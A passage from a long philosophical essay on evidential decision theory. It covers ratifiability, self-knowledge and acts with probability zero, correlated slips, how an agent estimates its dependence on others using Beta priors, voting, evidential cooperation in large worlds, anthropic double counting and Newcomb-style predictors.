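Some causal theorists don't accept the requirement either. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a problem with three acts and a reliable predictor who has forecast whether the agent will choose the third. The acts pay 5, 2 and 4 respectively if the predictor forecast the third act, and 1, 3 and 2 otherwise. Only the second act is ratifiable. But if the agent begins by thinking that the predictor probably forecast the third act, the first act has the highest CDT value, and Armendt thinks the agent should choose it. On Armendt's view, the agent should use anything new it learns by watching itself deliberate, but it has no further obligation to choose an act it would remain happy with.

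Ratifiability matters more for an agent that knows how it will choose. Skyrms considers an agent that knows it will maximise causal expected utility, whatever it learns beforehand, and knows how it breaks ties. He proves that such an agent must already give probability zero to every act that isn't ratifiable. It is therefore certain to defect against its copy, so P(C | C) is undefined. EDT and CDT can't conflict here because EDT's expected value for cooperating is also undefined. If a demon punishes the agent for doing what the demon predicted, no act is ratifiable, and an agent that cannot randomise cannot consistently know this much about itself.

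### The act with probability zero

An agent that knows it follows EDT faces the same difficulty. If it has worked out that EDT recommends cooperating with its copy, it is certain that it will cooperate, so defecting has probability zero and P(C | D) is undefined. But it needed P(C | D) to work out what EDT recommends.

Wei Dai raised this objection in an online discussion of EDT. An ideal Bayesian reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, including which act EDT selects. If it supposes that it performs any other act, it is supposing something it knows to be impossible. The conclusions it should draw from that supposition also depend on which act EDT selects, so the definition of EDT is circular. Wei Dai asked whether EDT was underspecified, whether the agent was meant to search for a fixed point, or whether it should use something other than Bayes' rule for these suppositions.

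One participant replied that the agent should suppose only that it sees itself perform the act, not that EDT selects the act. Wei Dai answered that if the agent knows it follows EDT, seeing itself perform the act implies that EDT selects it. The agent could still imagine a world in which it acts differently, but imagining this is not a Bayesian update and needs its own rules. CDT has such rules, since it cuts the links between an act and its causes. Someone else wanted to separate the decision rule from the model it works on, so that EDT could use conditional probabilities from any source. This makes the rule well defined but leaves open which probabilities the agent should use. Another view was that the model must describe an EDT agent in this situation, not people who acted for other reasons. That seems right, but an accurate model of an EDT agent has to include what EDT selects, so the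 circularity remains.

The general problem is that an agent inside the world it reasons about performs only one act. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with an agent called Emmy. Her choice is just another fact about her environment, so it is unclear what it means for her to choose an act that is better than the rest. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the agent's model to give every act a positive probability in every state. They accept that these probabilities misdescribe the agent, which in fact follows a fixed policy.

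Against a copy, the agent's choice depends on the value it substitutes for the undefined probability. Suppose it is certain that it will cooperate, so that cooperating is worth 1. If it uses x in place of P(C | D), defecting is worth 2x, so it prefers to cooperate, as predicted, when x is below 1/2, but prefers to defect, contrary to its prediction, when x is above 1/2. Suppose instead that it is certain it will defect, and uses y in place of P(C | C). Defecting is then worth 0 and cooperating 2y − 1, so it defects, as predicted, when y is below 1/2. If x and y are both below 1/2, cooperation and defection are both fixed points, and an agent that only looks for a consistent prediction could end up with either.

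### Private and shared slips

The agent can fill the gap by giving every act a tiny probability, as though it occasionally tried each one. *Two Notions of Best Response* uses this idea to define an evidential best response. An act qualifies if some infinitesimal change in the probabilities gives every act an expected utility and leaves this act at least as good as the others. The definition is permissive because only one such change is needed. Suppose an agent is certain that both it and its copy will cooperate. If its rare defections coincide with the copy's, defecting is worth 0 and cooperating is the best response. If they happen while the copy cooperates, defecting is worth 2 and is the best response.

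Suppose two agents both intend to cooperate, but each slips 1% of the time and defects by mistake. Their slips might be private, so that one agent's slip is unrelated to the other's. They might be shared, so that both agents slip or neither does. Or half might be shared, so that each agent slips 0.5% of the time from a cause that affects both and 0.5% from a cause of its own.

| Slips | P(C \| C) | P(C \| D) | d | EDT: cooperate / defect |
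|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.98 / 1.98 |
| Shared | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Half shared | 0.995 | 0.4975 | 0.4975 | 0.990 / 0.995 |

The agent prefers to defect when slips are private and to cooperate when they are shared. When half are shared, d is just short of the threshold, so the agent prefers to defect by a very small margin. Making slips rarer barely changes these results. If they happen one time in a million, the three values of d are still 0, 1 and almost exactly one half.

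With private slips, an agent that switches to defecting has no reason to switch back. Both agents now intend to defect and occasionally slip into cooperation, but d is still 0. With shared slips, an intention to defect doesn't last, because whenever the agent cooperates, its copy does too, and the agent gets 1 instead of 0. So the only fixed point is defection if the slips are private and cooperation if they are shared.

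This makes tiny probabilities a worse fix than they seem. Two exact copies would reach the same conclusion by deliberating, but if their slips are independent, each treats the other's choice as unrelated to its own, because it has estimated P(C | D) from accidental defections and not from cases in which its reasoning led to defection. Similarly, if an agent would press a certain button only while having a seizure, the EDT value of pressing the button is the value of having a seizure. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* adds that estimates conditional on very unlikely acts are inaccurate and open to manipulation. If the agent takes its estimates from a betting market, a wealthy trader can indefinitely keep the estimated value of an act so low that the agent never tries it.

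In Bas van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma with twins, each prisoner thinks that it might choose one act and end up doing the other, and that its tendency to slip in this way is highly correlated with its partner's. Armendt explains that this defeats the tickle defence even for an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires perfectly. Those beliefs and desires may screen off its choice from its partner's choice, but they don't produce its slips, so knowing them cannot screen off what it actually does from what its partner does.

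Eells and Elliott Sober replied in 1986 that a rational agent should regard the direction of its slips as random with respect to the outcome. If some outside force were going to make its act match its partner's however it deliberated, the agent would have no use for a theory of choice. Armendt accepts this only for the extreme case. An agent that carries out its decisions 99% of the time has every reason to deliberate, and shared slips still give it d = 1. Eells and Sober also suggested that decision theory is less applicable where the correlation partly enforces the act. Armendt doubts that applicability comes in degrees, and argues that EDT would still fail in cases where decision theory applies to a considerable degree. The failure Armendt has in mind is cooperation, but an evidentialist who is happy to cooperate with a copy would instead conclude that self-knowledge need not turn EDT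 into CDT.

*Egan and Agents* questions whether an agent should rely on evidence from an act that it won't perform. Its example, borrowed from the philosopher Huw Price, is a chocolate lover who knows that a state preceding migraine makes people eat chocolate. The state is already present or absent. If it is present, eating would be accurate evidence and refraining would be misleading, and if it is absent, the reverse. EDT has to trust the evidence from both acts to compare them, so it is sure to rely on some misleading evidence. The paper proposes that an agent who can foresee this should give the state the same probability under both acts, which leads it to eat the chocolate. But the same rule would make an agent defect against its copy, whose choice is just as causally independent of the agent's own. An evidentialist who thinks that copies should cooperate has no reason to accept a rule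 that sets d to zero by stipulation.

### One act or a whole policy

An agent can know its policy and still be misled by the evidence from its acts if it doesn't know what it is responding to. In an example from *Two Notions of Best Response*, a wizard curses the agent with probability 80% on even-numbered turns and 50% on odd ones. Eating a toad is unpleasant but weakens the curse. On even turns the agent does best to eat the toad and almost always does, and on odd turns it is indifferent and eats half the time. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the turn is even or odd. It refrains almost only on odd turns, so eating is evidence that the turn is even and a curse is likely. The agent therefore values eating at about 0.34 and refraining at about 0.5, although eating is at least as good on every turn. The turn number would be a tickle for this agent, and knowing it would correct the mistake.

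An agent with several decisions ahead of it can also choose how much of its own behaviour to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent that conditions only on its next act from one that conditions on its whole policy, and so on the kind of agent it is. CDT has no such distinction, because a CDT agent doesn't treat its acts as evidence about their causes.

They illustrate the difference with a longer version of the kitten problem. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying the parasite, and can first see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes any risk of illness. If it doesn't go, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if it is infected and 1 if it is healthy. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%. Petting is worth 1 and illness −10. Both kinds of evidential agent would decline to pet the kitten, since petting would be evidence of infection. The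 agent that conditions on its next act values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it pays the 4. The agent that conditions on its policy takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, even though it may never meet one. It values skipping the doctor at −3.5, so it doesn't go.

That last figure depends on how one represents a policy. Everitt and colleagues condition on the sequences of acts that fit the policy, and their model gives an agent that meets no kitten a meaningless second act with two equally likely options. If that agent had only one option, the same formula would give about −5.1, and the agent would see the doctor after all. Conditioning directly on the disposition not to pet lowers the chance of infection from 50% to 20%, which makes skipping the doctor worth −2. Many policies produce the same acts when the situations that would separate them never arise,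 so an agent's acts don't fully reveal its dispositions.

An agent that conditions on its policy can also approve of a plan that it won't carry out. Consider a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. If the predictor is 99% accurate, this agent values the plan to look and then take only that box at 990,000. An agent that conditions act by act values the same plan at 500,000. But once either agent has seen what the box contains, it prefers to take both boxes. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still follow at each later step, so both agents refuse to look.

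In their framework, the two kinds of conditioning coincide when the agent has just one act to perform, and the logical connection between two agents that run the same source code is left out. But even in a single donation game, a slip can make an agent's act differ from its policy. Suppose the two copies with private slips always share a policy. If the agent conditions on its act, d is 0 and it defects. If it conditions on its policy, cooperating means that its copy also intends to cooperate, and each of them succeeds 99% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.99. A policy of defecting has an expected payoff of only 0.01, which comes from rare slips into cooperation. So the agent chooses to cooperate, as long as it isn't already certain which policy it has. If it is certain, the other policy has probability zero, and the agent has the same problem with policies that it had with acts.

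## An agent in a crowd of similar agents

Most players know much less about each other than two copies do. When Scott Buresh used his own inclinations to estimate what Hofstadter's other friends would do, he was taking a sample of one from a population with an unknown rate of cooperation. An agent that treats its own choice as such a sample can calculate the strength of dependence d exactly.

### One draw from an unknown rate

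Suppose every agent in a population cooperates with the same probability r, independently of the others. If an agent knows r, its own choice gives it no evidence about the others' choices, because r screens off each choice from the rest. If it doesn't know r, its own choice gives it a little evidence about r, and therefore about what the others will choose.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of cooperators and defectors that the agent has already seen, though they need not be whole numbers. The agent expects the next player to cooperate with probability α/(α + β), and each choice it observes adds 1 to one of the counts. If it counts its own choice in the same way, then

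P(C | C) = (α + 1) / (α + β + 1)

P(C | D) = α / (α + β + 1)

and the difference is

d = 1 / (α + β + 1).

If the agent has also watched n other players, d is 1/(α + β + n + 1), whatever those players chose.

An agent that considers every rate equally likely has α = β = 1. Its two conditional probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so d = 1/3. When b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold for cooperation is 1/2, and d is too low. If b is 10 instead, as in the examples from here on, the threshold falls to 0.1, which d exceeds.

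| Others observed | d | Choice against one partner | Extra cooperators expected among a million unobserved agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | Cooperate | 333,333 |
| 5 | 0.125 | Cooperate | 125,000 |
| 8 | 0.091 | Defect | 90,909 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | Defect | 9,709 |

After 100 observations, d is about 0.01 and the agent defects, but it should still expect about 9,700 more cooperators in the rest of the population if it cooperates than if it defects. This doesn't matter in a game between pairs, since nearly all of those cooperators help someone else, but it does matter when each cooperator helps everyone. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes a version of Hofstadter's game in which each of twenty players can give $2 to every other player or take $5. Cooperating is better under EDT if 19 × 2 × d exceeds 5, which requires d to be above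 about 0.13. With a million other players and the same payoffs, the agent that has watched 100 people expects to gain about $19,400 from the extra cooperators, at a cost of $5.

### A regress that seems to end in defection

The agent in this model has not yet considered that the others are making the same calculation. If it does, it may reason as follows:

1. With a uniform prior, d is 1/3. Cooperating is worth 5.67 and defecting 3.33, so the agent cooperates.
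2. Similar agents will calculate likewise, so nearly all of them will cooperate, say 99%.
3. Now that the agent knows the rate, its own choice is no longer evidence and d is 0. Cooperating is worth 8.9 and defecting 9.9, so it defects.
4. Similar agents will follow this reasoning too, so nearly all of them will defect. The agent still knows the rate, d is still 0, and it defects again.

The prediction in the last step is a fixed point, so the loop stops at defection.

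The mistake is in the third step. The agent has concluded that it should expect a high rate, but it doesn't follow that it knows the rate. Two agents can both expect 99% of the others to cooperate and disagree completely about what their own defection would show:

| Prior | Expected rate | P(C \| C) | P(C \| D) | d | EDT: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 99, β = 1 | 99% | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.01 | 8.90 / 9.80 |
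| α = 0.099, β = 0.001 | 99% | 0.999 | 0.090 | 0.91 | 8.99 / 0.90 |
| α = 0.001, β = 0.099 | 1% | 0.910 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 8.10 / 0.01 |
| α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.01 | −0.80 / 0.10 |

The agent with α = 99 and β = 1 is like someone who has watched a hundred players, one of whom defected. If it defects too, it will think defectors are slightly more common than it had supposed. The agent with α = 0.099 and β = 0.001 is like someone who has seen almost no players. It thinks nearly everyone will make the same choice, very probably cooperation. If it defects, it will conclude that nearly everyone defects instead.

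An agent that has reached its forecast by reasoning is much more like the second of these. It expects the others to cooperate because its own calculation favoured cooperation and it thinks they calculate in the same way. If its calculation had favoured defection, it would have expected them to defect. Its confidence in a high rate therefore depends on its own choice, and it can't treat that rate as settled when it considers what would follow from a different choice. With d at 0.91, it prefers to cooperate, as it predicted, so cooperation is a fixed point. Defection isn't a fixed point under the same kind of uncertainty, because an agent with α = 0.001 and β = 0.099 expects almost universal defection but still prefers to cooperate.

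The agent has no grounds for setting d to 0 even if, as a defender of the loop might answer, it is certain that the others reason exactly as it does and so will cooperate. It would then also be certain that it will cooperate itself, which would make P(C | D) undefined.

The same point holds for priors that are not Beta distributions. If m is the expected rate, then

d = variance of r / [m(1 − m)].

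The variance measures how unsure the agent is about the rate. If the agent knows the rate, the variance is zero and so is d. The variance reaches its maximum, m(1 − m), if the agent is sure everyone will choose alike but unsure what they will choose, and then d is 1. The loop starts from a prior under which d is 1/3 and ends with a variance of zero, although the agent has observed nothing that would justify the change.

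### When observation settles the rate

Watching enough other agents justifies defecting. In the Beta model with b = 10, the agent cooperates only while α + β + n is below 9. An agent with a uniform prior therefore defects after seeing eight others, even if all eight cooperated. It then expects 8.09 from cooperating and 8.18 from defecting. The agent with α = 0.099 and β = 0.001 still cooperates after seeing eight cooperators but defects after nine. If it defects then, it will infer that about one agent in ten defects, since nine cooperators in a row would be very surprising if cooperation were rare.

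A direct report about the other players has the same effect. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' postcards on their way to the organiser and has learned to predict replies almost perfectly. The worker tells a player who was about to cooperate that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now adds almost nothing to that forecast, so the player defects. The worker tells everyone something similar, so nearly everyone defects. Players who heard that all the others were cooperating would defect too. The information would help any one player who received it alone, but it hurts the group when everyone receives it. Oesterheld proposes that players commit to cooperating before they hear the forecast, while their choices are still evidence about one another. He also argues that an agent should adopt a general policy of acting as it would have committed itself to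 act.

An agent can learn how often its partner would cooperate only by observing agents in the partner's position. Suppose that agents with uniform priors play in turn and each sees all the earlier choices. The first seven cooperate, and so does the eighth, who is indifferent. By the formula, the ninth should defect because it has seen eight cooperators. But if its partner has also seen eight cooperators, the ninth needs to know what agents do after seeing that many, and none of the players it watched had seen more than seven. It would have to watch enough players who had the same information as its partner, faced the same payoffs and reasoned in a similar way. If those players still differ from one another for private reasons, like the independent slips of two copies, the agent can learn how often that happens and should then defect.

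### Which agents count as similar

An agent's reference class is the group of agents whose choices it treats its own choice as evidence about. A reader of Hofstadter's column knows that six of his twenty friends cooperated. If that reader plays a donation game with another reader and puts all clever people in one class, d is 1/23, or about 0.04, and the reader should defect. But Hofstadter's friends chose before he had published his argument. If people who have read it form a separate class, and the reader hasn't observed any of their choices, d is back to 1/3 and the reader should cooperate.

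A Bayesian can use both classes, with a prior that includes a general rate of cooperation and some estimate of how far readers of the argument depart from it. The value of d would then fall somewhere between the two figures. Instead of choosing a class, the agent would have to judge how much the classes differ, and it may have little evidence for that either. Oesterheld doubts that the problem has a simple solution. He thinks the answer probably depends on the agent's prior, but that it still makes sense to think there is a correct one. Whether these correlations are objective is a further dispute.

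Oesterheld does propose one rule, which is that if an agent acts only for a certain reason, its act is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. Someone who cooperates only because of Hofstadter's argument gets no evidence about whether people who dismiss the argument will cooperate. The rule also stops an agent from defining the class of similar agents to suit itself. A player named Dennis might decide that the rational policy is for everyone to cooperate unless their name is Dennis. He prefers that policy because it benefits him, and another player, Dana, has the same kind of reason to make an exception for herself. So if Dennis defects on these grounds, he has evidence that Dana will defect too, not that she will cooperate as his policy requires.

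Often only some of the crowd reason as the agent does. If a share s of possible partners belongs to the agent's class and the rest are unrelated to it, the overall strength of dependence is s times its value within the class. If one partner in five is in the class and d within it is one third, overall dependence is about 0.07, so the agent defects at b = 10. To cooperate, it would need to think that at least three in ten were in its class.

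Some agents' choices might even be negatively correlated with the deciding agent's. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a paper on EDT and voting, gives the example of an undecided voter who chooses more or less at random but always backs the loser. Under EDT, this voter should vote for the worse candidate. Such cases can't be the norm, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always match. Oesterheld shows that among n agents the average covariance between two choices, a measure of how much they vary together, can't fall below −1/[4(n − 1)], which is close to zero in a large crowd, but can be as high as 1/4.

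Voting is the paper's main example of a real crowd. A voter in a safe state has almost no chance of changing its result. But voters in the same demographic groups tend to behave alike, and some people similar to this voter live in swing states. The voter's decision to turn out is therefore evidence that the better candidate will win, so EDT may recommend voting where CDT doesn't. One objection is that polls and past results already give the voter far more evidence than one vote could. The paper replies that the outcome in swing states is still uncertain, and that data about other voters can also show how similar they are to this voter.

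The Beta model supports part of each position. Evidence that the voter belongs to a uniform group makes d larger, while observing more of the group's members makes it smaller. If the voter starts with a uniform prior, resembles ten million other people and has seen whether 1,000 of them intend to vote, d is only about 0.001, but that is still about 10,000 extra votes. The paper cites an estimate that one vote in a swing state has a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election. If all the extra votes were in swing states, they would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of deciding it.

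That figure overstates EDT's advantage. Whatever brings out the voter's own side may also bring out the other side, as the paper acknowledges. Each of the 10,000 people also gives up time to vote, so a voter who cares equally about everyone's time must multiply the time lost by the same factor as the benefit. The correlation then helps mainly in safe states, where the voter's own ballot can do little but some of the correlated ballots can do more.

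### How people predict others from themselves

People use their own choices to predict what others will do. In one experiment, researchers asked students to carry a sign around campus. Those who refused believed a clear majority of other students would also refuse, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Psychologists call this tendency the false consensus effect, and many have treated it as an error.

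Dawes (1999) objected that much of the false consensus effect is sound inference. If the base rate of a behaviour is evidence about what an individual will do, then what an individual does, oneself included, is evidence about the base rate. With a uniform prior over the cooperation rate, someone who cooperates should estimate it at two thirds and someone who defects should estimate it at one third. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. SPSP notes that the effect is much stronger in minorities, and the model also explains why. If only 10% of people would cooperate, cooperators overestimate their own numbers by 57 points, while defectors underestimate theirs by 23.

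But this defence works only while people know little about others. Someone who has seen 100 other choices should give their own choice the same weight as any one of those, so cooperators' and defectors' estimates should differ by about one percentage point. Larger gaps persist in elections, where information is plentiful. In the American presidential election of 2008 and several statewide elections in 2010, committed supporters of rival candidates regularly differed by 20–30% over how likely each candidate was to win, according to *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (2012). A voter who has seen a poll of 1,000 people should adjust their forecast of the result by only a tenth of a percentage point to account for their own vote. Even in a very close race where forecasts are typically wrong by three points, that would change a candidate's estimated probability of winning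 by little more than one point. Wishful thinking, or friends and news sources that lean the same way, would explain the gap better.

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested whether people also choose acts for the sake of this kind of evidence. They gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about who decides elections. According to student notes archived as Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, participants imagined supporting Party A in a country with two parties of four million supporters each and four million independent voters. Under one theory, supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates and the independents would decide the result. Under the other, the independents would split evenly, and the party that got more of its own supporters to vote would win. A single vote has the same causal effect under both theories, but only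 under the second is a supporter's decision to vote evidence that their party will win. More students said they would vote under the second theory.

An EDT agent would do the same, but so would someone who mistakenly thought their vote could cause others to vote. According to Wikisum, the students who heard the second theory were more likely to believe their decision would affect other supporters, which suggests that at least some made this mistake. The students were also only saying what they would do in an imaginary election.

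Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment involved a real act. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some students that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold better after exercise, and told others that such people tolerate it worse. The students' tolerance changed in the direction they had heard was linked to a long life. This is close to the smoking lesion, since holding on longer can't lengthen anyone's life. By the tickle defence, a student who knew they were holding on to get good news should have taken no comfort from it, so the behaviour makes more sense if the students hid their motive from themselves.

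The prisoner's dilemma is the closest match to the Beta model. *Thinking through uncertainty* reports that many people defect when they know the other player's choice, whichever it is, but cooperate when they don't know it. An EDT agent would show the same pattern if it thought the other player was similar enough, because d is zero once it knows the other's choice. The paper instead attributes the pattern to a failure to think through each possibility, and discusses it in connection with "quasi-magical thinking". The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

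### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld thinks that people on Earth usually have so much other evidence about each other that their own choices add little. His paper is about a much larger crowd. If the universe is vast, or there are many universes, many distant agents probably face similar choices and think about them similarly. They can't affect each other, but some care about what happens far away. Oesterheld called cooperation among such agents multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

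In Oesterheld's example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a place where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering a bit more, which is worth 1 to it, or support a flourishing society that is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art has run out of good ways to make its world more interesting, but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the two agents think alike, generosity by the first is evidence that the second will be generous too. Oesterheld argues that all such agents should ideally pursue the same weighted sum of their values.

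Even weak dependence can be enough when the crowd is large. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents are unrelated to this one, and that its cooperation raises the probability that each of the remaining billion cooperates by one percentage point. The agent should then expect ten million more cooperators. Suppose there are ten equally common sets of values, and each cooperator gives up one unit for its own values to produce one unit for each of the other nine. Of the extra cooperators, nine million each produce one unit for the agent's values, and the one million who share those values each give up one unit. The agent's values therefore gain a net eight million units, and the agent's own sacrifice is one. All agents with the same values gain from the same improvement, so the benefit isn't divided among a billion recipients as money would be.

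Oesterheld distinguishes this reasoning from Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dictates what someone does. He argues that a small effect on each of many mostly independent agents makes it very likely that many of them will cooperate. He compares this to drawing repeatedly from a box in which one ball in a thousand is blue, which will almost certainly produce some blue balls. But someone who already knows the proportion of blue balls learns nothing from their own draw. The agent's choice is evidence only because the others share a rate of cooperation that it doesn't know. In the earlier example with a million agents, suppose that half of the 100 observed players cooperated. The agent then expects 9,700 more cooperators if it cooperates than if it defects. But because it is uncertain about the rate, the total could easily be 49,000 higher or lower than it expects,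 so it could never detect the expected gain by counting cooperators.

It is harder to say who belongs to the class. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to objections, allows that agents may form separate clusters, each correlated only among themselves. Some distant agents may already know so much about us that, from their perspective, our choices are settled and theirs are no evidence about ours. Learning more about them could weaken the dependence in the other direction, which raises the question of when to stop learning about other civilisations. The dependence may also run in a circle, with Alice's choice evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's and Charlie's about Alice's. Alice should then probably benefit Charlie, because Charlie's decision to help is evidence that Alice makes a similar decision, from which Charlie gains.

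The same piece recommends working to make future AI systems cooperate in this way. It argues that anyone who does this joins the class of civilisations that are genuinely trying to cooperate, which is evidence that others will too. A half-hearted attempt would be evidence of half-hearted attempts elsewhere. A reader objected that a person's current intentions and later actions may belong to different classes. If they eventually have a chance to help distant agents at some sacrifice to themselves, their choice will be evidence about others who face that choice, not about people who once formed a good intention. The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose predecessor supported some of the early research, says in its *Overview* that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

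### Counting the crowd twice

The number of similar agents matters in ECL, and an agent's own existence may be evidence about that number. According to the self-indication assumption, an agent should favour possible worlds in proportion to how many observers in them have its evidence. If a world with a thousand agents in its position and a world with a million initially seem equally likely, the larger world is a thousand times more probable under this rule. An EDT agent that cares about everyone then also counts a thousand times as many correlated choices in the larger world, so that world gets a million times the weight in its decision, which critics call double counting.

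Paul Christiano illustrates the charge with a calculator that is 99% reliable. An agent thinks a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and its calculator shows "true". Christiano thinks the agent should clearly bet at odds of 99 to 1. Now suppose that a hundred copies of the agent each have such a calculator. If the statement is true, about 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, about one does. An agent that updates on seeing "true" gives the statement odds of 99 to 1. If it also reasons that every copy that sees "true" will bet as it does, it counts 99 winning bets if the statement is true and one losing bet if it is false, and so accepts odds of up to 9,801 to 1.

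Someone can exploit an agent that reasons like this. In a case from Rachael Briggs, here with convenient numbers, Beauty takes a bet on a fair coin on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. She then goes to sleep. She wakes once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, with no memory of the other waking. Each time, she can take a second bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. By the self-indication assumption, heads now has a probability of one third. As an EDT agent, she expects to make the same choice both times if the coin landed tails, so the second bet is worth

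1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 12 ≈ 1.67.

She accepts it and loses $2 in total whichever way the coin landed. If she had kept the probability of heads at one half, she would have valued the second bet at −3.5 and declined it.

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, replies that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together guarantee a loss and will commit to taking only the first. If she can't commit, she wakes with evidence that the coin probably landed tails, and she should act on it. The plan she would have preferred on Sunday no longer matters, because she isn't choosing from that position.

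DiGiovanni adds that refusing to update can also lead to bad policies. In one example, God tosses a coin in a room of ten people. On heads, one person chosen at random gets a red jacket, and on tails, everyone does. Anyone with a red jacket may take a bet that pays, say, $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A selfish agent who doesn't update on having a red jacket values the bet at $2 and takes it. But before the toss, a policy of taking it was worth 0.05 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.25 to each person. An agent who does update gives heads a 1/11 probability and declines.

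So updating costs the EDT agent money in Beauty's case, where it counts all its correlated bets, and saves it money in the jacket case, where it counts only its own. DiGiovanni argues that an agent's opinion about how a coin landed shouldn't depend on whether it is selfish or which decision theory it follows. This is a good reason not to choose beliefs by the bets they lead to, but updating still leaves Beauty $2 poorer whenever she can't commit on Sunday.

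## An agent predicted from others like it

Agents in a large crowd can be evidence about one another even if none of them knows that the others exist. In a donation game, though, the other player may have an opinion about this particular agent and act on it. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden distinguishes two ways an agent's cooperation can be evidence that the other player cooperates. The other player may resemble the agent and reach the same decision for similar reasons, or it may predict the agent's choice and respond to the prediction. Finnveden studies only the first and assumes "no prediction", meaning that nothing the other player observes, apart from its own choice and the effects of that choice, is correlated with what the agent does.

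### Resemblance and reciprocity

Christiano draws the same distinction with a story in which two civilisations meet once through a wormhole. One person from each plays a single game. A player who cooperates has a 1% chance of dying, and a player who defects gives the other a 2% chance of dying. This is a donation game with b twice c, so a selfish EDT agent cooperates if d is above 1/2. Christiano divides d into two parts and adds a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on evidence:

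- K, or kindness, is how much the agent values the other player's survival compared with its own.
- C, or correlation, is the part of d that comes from the two players' deciding in similar ways.
- R, or reciprocity, is the part of d that comes from the other player's prediction and its response to that prediction.

The agent should cooperate if K + C + R is above 0.5. This rule is slightly too favourable to cooperation, because it omits the 1% risk that the other player takes by cooperating, which an agent that values the other player's life should count. For example, if K is 0.3 and C + R is 0.21, the sum is 0.51, but an agent that counts this risk should defect. Christiano later said that "similarity" would have been a better name for C, since R is a correlation too.

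Reciprocity requires the other player to predict the agent well and to respond suitably to that prediction. Suppose the other player predicts correctly 90% of the time, whatever the agent does, and cooperates with probability 0.8 if it expects cooperation and 0.1 if it expects defection. The agent's cooperation then raises the probability of a prediction of cooperation by 0.8, and that prediction raises the probability that the other player cooperates by 0.7, so R is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the predictions are only 80% accurate, R falls to 0.42, which is no longer enough on its own. R is zero for a perfect predictor that always defects, and negative for one that cooperates less often when it expects cooperation.

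Christiano doubts that R is usually large. A friend may predict the agent well, but mostly from its past behaviour, which the agent also knows about, so the agent learns little more about the prediction from its present choice. A commenter on Christiano's account thought he was underestimating how well people predict their friends, but accuracy alone doesn't determine whether R is large, because R depends on how much the prediction varies with the part of the decision that the agent hasn't yet made.

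The two routes combine when the other player is a weak predictor. It may know only that the agent is the kind of person who overthinks things. If it has accurate beliefs about how such people behave, and the agent's choice is evidence about how they behave, then the choice is also evidence about the prediction.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) represent both routes with the same kind of function. If the agent cooperates with probability p, the other player cooperates with probability F(p), whether that player predicts the agent or resembles it. For an agent that doesn't randomise, d is F(1) − F(0), so EDT recommends the same action in both cases. But the information that would reduce d to zero, if the agent learned it, differs between the two routes.

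### A predictor that watched someone else

Consider a Newcomb predictor that has never studied the agent. It watched one other agent like this one choose, and it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if that agent took one box. The transparent box holds $1,000. If the agent starts with a uniform prior over the rate of one-boxing, the Beta formula gives a probability of 2/3 that the observed agent took one box if this agent does, and 1/3 if this agent takes both. So

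EU(one box) = 2/3 × 1,000,000 ≈ 666,667

EU(two boxes) = 1/3 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 ≈ 334,333.

Here d is only 1/3, but the threshold is 0.001, so an EDT agent takes one box. This is very nearly Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, with the predictor only delivering the money. Neal calculates that with stakes like these, EDT recommends cooperating until the agent's knowledge of similar people amounts to about a thousand observations, evenly split.

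Observations made by the predictor have the opposite effect. Suppose it watches several agents and does what the majority's choice suggests, while this agent still knows nothing about their choices:

| Agents the predictor watched | Probability of the million: one box / two boxes | EDT: one box / two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 / 0.333 | 666,667 / 334,333 |
| 3 | 0.700 / 0.300 | 700,000 / 301,000 |
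| 101 | 0.748 / 0.252 | 747,573 / 253,427 |
| Very many | 0.750 / 0.250 | 750,000 / 251,000 |

More data helps the predictor identify the majority, but the agent may belong to the minority, so the probability of a match never exceeds 75%. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that gives the same values as the last row. It either simulates the agent or fills the box at random, each with probability one half.

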